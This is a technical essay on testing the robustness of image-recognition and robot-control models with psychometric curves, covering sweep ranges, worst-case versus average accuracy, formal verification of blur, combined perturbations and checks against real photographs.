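How long people should see each image depends on the purpose of the comparison. A psychologist who uses a network as a model of human vision needs to limit viewing time so that people can't use feedback processing that the network lacks. An engineer whose system will replace a driver or a guard needs to know how well that person performs with normal viewing time. A model that matches people who see an image for 200 milliseconds may still do worse than a driver who watches a dark shape for two seconds.

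The human curve is a useful lower bound on the accuracy that is possible, though models can exceed it. When people recognise an object, the picture must contain enough information to identify it. If people name 75% of a set of noisy pictures and a network names 44%, the network is missing information that a better one could use. Human failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent. VGG-16 found some information at 1% contrast when people were guessing, and the best models in the VCR study did the same under heavy noise.

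Networks and people can also be equally accurate but make different errors. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018) found that networks beat people on hard pictures and fell short on easy ones. The errors on easy pictures may matter more, because other road users will expect a car to notice an object that is obvious to them. To find such errors, a tester has to compare answers picture by picture. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures. Only agreement above 68% suggests that they find the same pictures difficult.

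Even close agreement doesn't prove that a model works as people do. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, adjusted 20 vision models to predict 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each adjusted model to generate artificial answers, and fitted all 20 models to those answers. The model that had generated the answers was the best fit less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers.

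The risk is greatest when researchers adjust a model to fit human data, which the psychometric curve studies above did not do. But an accuracy curve contains far less detail than millions of separate judgements, so many different mechanisms could produce the same curve. Evidence from the brain can help. In 2022, RichardWebster and colleagues found that models whose similarity judgements resembled people's also tended to have activity resembling that in animals' brains.

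The comparison also depends on which people are tested. The 2017 study used students in their twenties, and the VCR study used whoever accepted the job online. People's ability to recognise faces varies widely, from those who can't do it at all to super-recognisers, so a program could beat the average person and still be worse than a trained examiner.

The task should determine how accurate a system in use needs to be. If volunteers find only 25% of the hidden people in a set of drone photographs and a detector finds 30%, the detector is above the human curve, but a rescue team that relied on it would still miss most of the people it was looking for.

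## What a sweep over a limited range leaves out

The tester usually chooses where a sweep stops. Occlusion has a natural maximum of 100%, but Gaussian blur has none, so the area under the blur curve depends on where the tester stops, as RichardWebster and colleagues warn. This choice can change which of two models appears more robust.

Take two new invented models. Model A has an accuracy of 0.90 up to σ = 2, falls in a straight line to 0.10 at σ = 4, and stays there. Model B falls in a straight line from 0.80 at σ = 0 to 0.40 at σ = 8. Their average accuracies depend on the range:

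| Range of σ tested | 0 to 3 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 | 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, average accuracy | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Model B, average accuracy | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A has the higher average accuracy if the blur sweep runs from σ = 0 to 3, but B leads by 20 points if it runs to 8. The accuracy curves cross at σ = 2.6, but the averages don't tie until the sweep reaches 4. If the sweep stops between those values, A has the higher average even though B is more accurate at the strongest blur tested. The lower bound also matters, since sweeping from 2 to 4 instead of 0 to 4 turns the tie into a 15-point lead for B.

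The 50% thresholds, 3 for A and 6 for B, stay the same as long as the sweep reaches them. If the sweep stops at 5, the tester can report A's threshold but can say only that B's is above 5.

### Ways to set the bounds

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, set the lower bound on perturbation strength with a reference model, a ResNet-18 trained on five groups of animals. They started with a very weak perturbation and strengthened it until the model's accuracy began to fall. They set the upper bound at the strength where people would find the picture visually disturbing.

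The lower bound applies only to the reference model. A weaker model could fail below it, and a much stronger one might show no loss of accuracy anywhere in the range. The upper bound depends on how a picture looks, not on whether people can still recognise the object. The occlusion range was narrow, with square masks covering 5% to 15% of the image size, whereas real objects in the IRUO study often hid more than half of the target.

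Other testers drop levels that seem too strong. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a vision model's internal representations, leaves out the strongest of ImageNet-C's five levels because the damage often obscures the object. Agnihotri and colleagues used only level 3, citing earlier work that found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. Dropping levels avoids scoring models on unrecognisable pictures, but it can remove pictures that a good model would recognise. The best models were more accurate than people under heavy noise in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (the VCR study).

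In robotics, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a more careful approach in *LIBERO-RIG*. They tested models that control a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They changed the robot's hardware in 11 ways, such as turning the camera or wearing down the gripper's pads, and measured how often the robot completed its task. Each change had five levels. For example, they turned the camera by 2, 5, 10, 15 and 25 degrees.

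The levels start small so that they fall on both sides of the point where performance drops. Averaged over eight models and all the changes, this worked well:

| Level | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 93.2% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 76.7% | 59.1% | 50.9% |

The sweep didn't reach a threshold for every type of change. When the researchers added errors to the arm position reported to the models, seven of the eight still completed at least 80% of tasks at the highest error level. For those seven, the sweep shows only that the threshold lies beyond the errors tested.

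Cui and colleagues also checked whether the tasks were still possible by replaying a human demonstration under every altered camera view. In 5% of the camera tests, an object needed for the task never came into view. In one group of tasks, a model's success rate fell to 23% even though the objects were always visible, so the drop was due to the model. A tester working with photographs could ask people to name the objects at the upper bound, with no time limit. If people can name them, a model's failure there can also be attributed to the model.

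Cui and colleagues don't claim that their levels match how much real robots drift. Their results may show that a model tolerates a camera turned by 10 degrees, but someone still has to measure how far cameras turn when people bump into them.

Bounds can also come from the conditions expected in use. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, calculates blur with a formula from the sensor's manufacturer. The formula's inputs are the target's horizontal and vertical offsets, its brightness, and a σ that depends on how the sensor was made. The study examines a fixed range of values for each input. If those ranges match the sensors in use, the upper bound has a clear meaning for the detector's buyers.

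The best sweep usually covers the expected range and continues until accuracy has clearly fallen. The average over the expected range predicts performance in use, while the threshold shows how much margin remains if conditions get worse.

### Beyond the last level

If a sweep ends before accuracy has fallen far, the data don't determine accuracy past the last level tested, even though the fitted curve can be extended there.

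Suppose a sixteen-way classifier has an accuracy of 90% at σ = 2 and 85% at σ = 3, where the sweep ends. The tester fits a logistic curve with a chance level of 1/16 and a lapse rate of 0.05, once using σ and once using log σ. Both curves pass through the two points, and they differ by at most 1.5 percentage points between σ = 0 and σ = 3, too little to detect with 200 images. At σ = 8, though, the curve fitted to σ predicts an accuracy of 20%, while the curve fitted to log σ predicts 56%. Their 50% thresholds are σ = 5.8 and σ = 9.2.

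Resampling the images wouldn't reveal this uncertainty, because every resample assumes the same kind of curve.

Real curves can also turn sharply, as DeiT-B's did under uniform noise in the VCR study. A tester who stopped the sweep before the drop would have had no reason to expect DeiT-B to fall below DeiT-S. Only testing the stronger levels can reveal such a drop. Until then, the tester should end the plotted line at the last level tested and, if that is level 3, report any threshold not yet reached as "above 3".

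### Borji's argument against bounded perturbations

Much research on robustness concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. Researchers usually keep the alteration below a fixed limit, low enough that people won't notice it. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that this limit is contrived and has misled the field.

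Borji asks why a tampered traffic sign would have to look normal to people. An attacker could put an obvious sticker on it when nobody is watching. If a system checks millions of faces, having a person look at every picture would defeat its purpose. He argues that errors caused by visible changes matter just as much and may be more common.

He illustrates the point with hypothetical psychometric curves for people and two models. All three fall in a reversed S as the perturbation grows, and one model's curve lies below the other's. A fully robust model would keep an accuracy of 1 at every level. The usual definition of robustness requires good performance only at the far left of the plot, where the change is too small to see.

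Borji would instead count any change that leaves the correct answer the same, including blur, rotation and changes in size. This moves the upper bound to the point where the object is no longer identifiable. The correct answer comes from experts or physical measurements, so the bound doesn't depend on what an average person can recognise. But somebody still has to decide when a blurred dog stops being identifiable, and experts may disagree.

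The curves are invented, so they illustrate his argument without supporting it. Laugros and colleagues provide some experimental support, concluding that robustness to adversarial examples and robustness to common perturbations are independent. If so, good results at the far left of the plot are weak evidence of good results elsewhere on it. There is also some contrary evidence, since one of the three best models under Gaussian noise in the VCR study was adversarially trained. However, that model was also large and recent, and the study's other three adversarially trained models were not among the best three.

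Limiting the range is legitimate when the limits match the operating conditions. If a factory camera has a fixed lens and never produces a blur above σ = 3, a test from 0 to 3 covers everything the buyer needs to know about blur. Accuracy at σ = 8 is irrelevant unless the camera breaks. In the example above, the factory could reasonably choose model A, provided that mild and strong blur are equally common within that range.

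I find this reply convincing when the bound comes from measurements of the camera. It doesn't justify the bound Borji criticizes, which allows only changes too small for people to see, because the effects of weather and worn lenses aren't limited in that way. That limit is realistic only when an attacker has to avoid being noticed.

Borji also claims that the bound has led researchers to focus on the wrong kinds of model, and that existing network designs may be unable to solve the problem. These claims may be true, but he doesn't test them in his essay.

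### Between the tested levels

A model that recognises an image at two tested levels can still fail on it at an untested level between them, because a very small change to the image can cause a failure.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that shifting a picture by a single pixel could make networks give very different answers, even though the shift was not chosen to cause errors. Newer models have the same weakness. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that tiny shifts greatly changed the probability DINOv2 gave to the correct label for a golf ball, although the ball stayed fully in view.

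A sweep that shifts pictures by 0, 10 and 20 pixels could miss a failure at 11. This affects the curve less than the results for any one picture, because different pictures fail at different shifts and some recover where others fail. Average accuracy at 11 pixels will therefore usually be close to accuracy at 10. The curve would show a narrow dip only if many pictures failed at the same level. A striped occluder might cause one if its spacing matched the patches a transformer uses.

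*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) measured how many failures a coarse grid misses. The study counted a picture as recognised only if the network was right under every tested combination of rotation and shift. In a subset of the experiments, a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly, so most of the pictures that could fail had already failed on the coarser grid. A sweep with five levels has much wider gaps, so it may miss more.

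Adding levels near the threshold narrows the gaps between tested levels, as does drawing levels at random. For some perturbations, the tester can cover every possible level. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out that when a blur averages the pixels in a square, the square's side must be a whole number of pixels. A 224-by-224-pixel picture allows 223 sizes, from 2 to 224, and a program can test them all.

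### Guarantees over an interval

Gaussian blur has infinitely many levels, so no program can test each one. Researchers can instead use formal verification to try to prove that a network's answer stays the same throughout an interval of blur levels.

Brückner and Lomuscio do this for blur, camera shake and sharpening in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*. They write each perturbation so that its strength enters the calculation linearly. In a simple version, a strength t blends the original picture with a blurred copy. If a pixel has the value 200 in the original and 120 in the copy, its value at strength t is 200 − 80t. Every pixel changes linearly with t, so a single linear layer in front of the network can produce all the blended pictures from t.

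The verifier then calculates limits on the network's scores for all values of t from 0 to 1. If the lowest possible score for "dog" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network must answer "dog" for every t in that range. The limits are often too loose to prove this, in which case the verifier splits the interval and tries each part separately. Brückner and Lomuscio report that their method found proofs on several standard benchmarks where the method they compared it with could prove nothing.

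For each strength t, a tester could plot the share of pictures for which the network is proven to answer correctly at every strength from 0 to t. The true share of pictures that never fail over that range is at least this high, and may be higher because the network can be correct even where no proof has been found.

The proof covers only the pictures, the network and the kind of change that the verifier checked. In the simple version above, the halfway point between sharp and blurred is a sharp picture with a blurred one laid over it. Gaussian blur with half the σ looks different, so the proof wouldn't cover it. *veriFIRE* has a related limit, because it trains a second network to imitate the manufacturer's blur formula and the proof applies to the imitation. According to the study, the resulting error is negligible beside the sensor's own noise.

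Many realistic changes are still hard to verify. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports that existing methods cover only a narrow part of what can happen while a camera forms an image. The paper extends formal proofs to three-dimensional camera movements and finds that a runway classifier is vulnerable to them.

### Average and worst case at the same level

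One perturbation level can include many different pictures. Suppose a patch that hides 20% of an object can go in 25 positions, and a network fails on each of 100 photographs at exactly one position. Average accuracy at 20% occlusion is 96%, but there is no photograph that the network recognises at every position.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured this gap for rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture in each direction. They tested each picture at all 775 combinations of 31 rotations, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted it as recognised only if the network was right every time.

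| Pictures | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

For 59% of the ImageNet pictures that the network recognised unaltered, at least one combination of rotation and shift made it fail. Random combinations caused far fewer failures. Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures made networks more robust to random changes, but worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was still only 34%. A model's average curve can therefore improve a lot while its worst case hardly changes.

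Training on the most harmful of ten random changes to each picture, and taking a vote among the network's predictions for several altered copies, raised the worst-case figure to 56%. Testing a model with ten random changes per picture also takes little compute, but it misses rare failures. Ten tries will find a failure 65% of the time if the model fails on a picture in 10% of positions, but only 10% of the time if it fails in 1% of them.

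The difference also appears within the range of training conditions. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) rendered training and test images of objects with camera and lighting settings drawn from the same fixed range. A search within that range found widespread failures after subtle changes in viewpoint or lighting.

Sometimes the harmful cases are easy to describe. Cui and colleagues made the gripper's pads smaller or larger by the same percentage and grouped both changes into one level. When they replayed human demonstrations, the smaller, worn pads had little effect on success at any level, but the largest pads cut the success rate to between 37% and 72% of normal. Separate curves for smaller and larger pads would show this difference better than an average.

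Average accuracy is the right measure when positions and directions vary by chance and occasional errors are acceptable. The worst case matters when an attacker can choose the position, or when one failure could cause serious harm. Plotting the share of pictures recognised in every tested position alongside average accuracy shows both.

### Several perturbations at once

An image taken at dusk may be blurred, noisy and low in contrast, but most sweeps vary only one of these at a time. With three perturbations at ten levels each, separate sweeps need 30 tests, while testing every combination needs 1,000.

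Curves measured for one perturbation at a time don't determine accuracy when two are combined. Suppose accuracy is 90% on clean pictures, 80% with some blur and 70% in dim light. If the combination causes no new failures, accuracy with both is 70% when every picture that fails under blur also fails in dim light, and 60% when blur and dim light cause failures on different pictures. Accuracy could be far lower if each perturbation removes the details that the network uses to recognize pictures under the other. It could also be higher than with one perturbation alone, since a little blur can smooth away noise.

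Engstrom and colleagues found that the harm to accuracy accumulated when they combined rotations and shifts with tiny changes to the pixels. Robustness to the pixel changes also didn't make models robust to rotations and shifts, so showing robustness to both would require testing both. Cui and colleagues list testing only one change at a time as a limitation of their benchmark.

Testing only pairs of perturbations would reduce the 1,000 tests to 300. Another option is to test each image with a randomly drawn combination. With 200 images, 30 separate tests require 6,000 answers, and that many answers could cover all 1,000 combinations six times each. Six answers are too few to judge one combination, but fitting a model to all 6,000 could show whether blur lowers accuracy more in dim light. If the tester knows which conditions occur together in use, it makes sense to draw those combinations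 more often.

*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* notes that existing verification methods also handle blur-like distortions and independent pixel noise separately, and proposes a method that covers both at once.

### Perturbations that nobody swept

A tester can sometimes use one perturbation in place of a similar one. Laugros and colleagues trained networks on one kind of blur or noise and tested them on others. They scored robustness as accuracy on perturbed pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones. For defocus blur, the score was 0.61 without special training, 0.96 after training on glass blur and 0.90 after training on motion blur. Training on any one of three kinds of noise raised the score to at least 0.96 on all three. They found no such overlap between the other perturbations they tested.

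The noise result seems to contradict the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, in which a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing under uniform noise. The strength of the noise may explain the difference. The noise in the tests by Laugros and colleagues was fairly mild, since a network without special training kept about 80% of its accuracy. Robustness that carries over between mild perturbations may not carry over between strong ones.

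The ranking of two classifiers can also reverse from one kind of perturbation to another. *Barnamala* (2026) compared a new classifier for handwritten Devanagari characters with an older one, MallaNet, at five levels each of noise, blur and reduced contrast.

| Average accuracy | Noise | Blur | Contrast | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnamala | 54.7% | 97.0% | 75.5% | 75.7% |
| MallaNet | 66.9% | 37.6% | 11.5% | 38.7% |

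On a test with noise alone, MallaNet would have scored 12 points higher than Barnamala. Barnamala has a much higher overall average, however. If blur and low contrast were equally common, noise would have to make up more than 83% of the conditions for MallaNet to have the higher average.

A narrow test can be especially misleading when a model has trained on the kind of change being tested. In *LIBERO-RIG*, OFT-Plus had the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but was also trained with altered camera views. It completed 79% of tasks when the main camera moved, compared with 59% for OpenVLA-OFT. The two models were within 2 points on all the changes that didn't involve the main camera. Cui and colleagues observe that OFT-Plus would appear robust on a benchmark that tested only camera changes.

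Leaving out a perturbation because it seems harmless is risky. The same researchers predicted that changing how often the robot receives commands would have only a mild effect, but when they cut the rate from 20 commands a second to five, success fell from 93% to 15%.

Laugros and colleagues chose which perturbations to test in a reasonable way. They collected 17 from uses such as video surveillance, production lines and driving, then removed those that did little harm or overlapped with others, leaving ten. But they measured harm on only one network, at strengths they chose. They removed JPEG compression because the network kept over 97% of its accuracy, but stronger compression or another network could have led them to keep it. Briefly testing each model on every perturbation at high strength would be safer.

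### From edited pictures to real conditions

Even a complete set of edited pictures may not predict accuracy in real weather. Agnihotri and colleagues tested models on street scenes under artificial and real conditions. The squared correlation between the two sets of scores, which is the share of the variation between models that a straight-line fit accounts for, was 75% for snow but only 12% for fog and 7% for night. Artificial snow predicted the results well even though it looks different from real snow, so how realistic a perturbation looks is a poor guide to whether it will predict accuracy in real conditions.

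Each model's worst result among the 15 kinds of artificial damage predicted its performance on the real photographs slightly better than its average result did. But the two scores ranked the models almost identically, so there is little reason to prefer either one when choosing a model.

Neither score shows whether the threshold is in the right place. The most direct check is to photograph the same kinds of object at a few measured levels of the real condition and plot the results on the artificial curve. For fog, the level could be the contrast remaining in a distant sign. With 100 independent photographs at each level, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, which is small enough to detect a large shift.

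If the points from real photographs lie on the curve, the tester has some reason to trust the curve between them. If accuracy is the same at mild levels but falls sooner in real fog, the tester can move the threshold to match. If accuracy is lower at every level, the photographs may contain something else that harms recognition, such as water on the lens or glare from headlights, which needs its own sweep.
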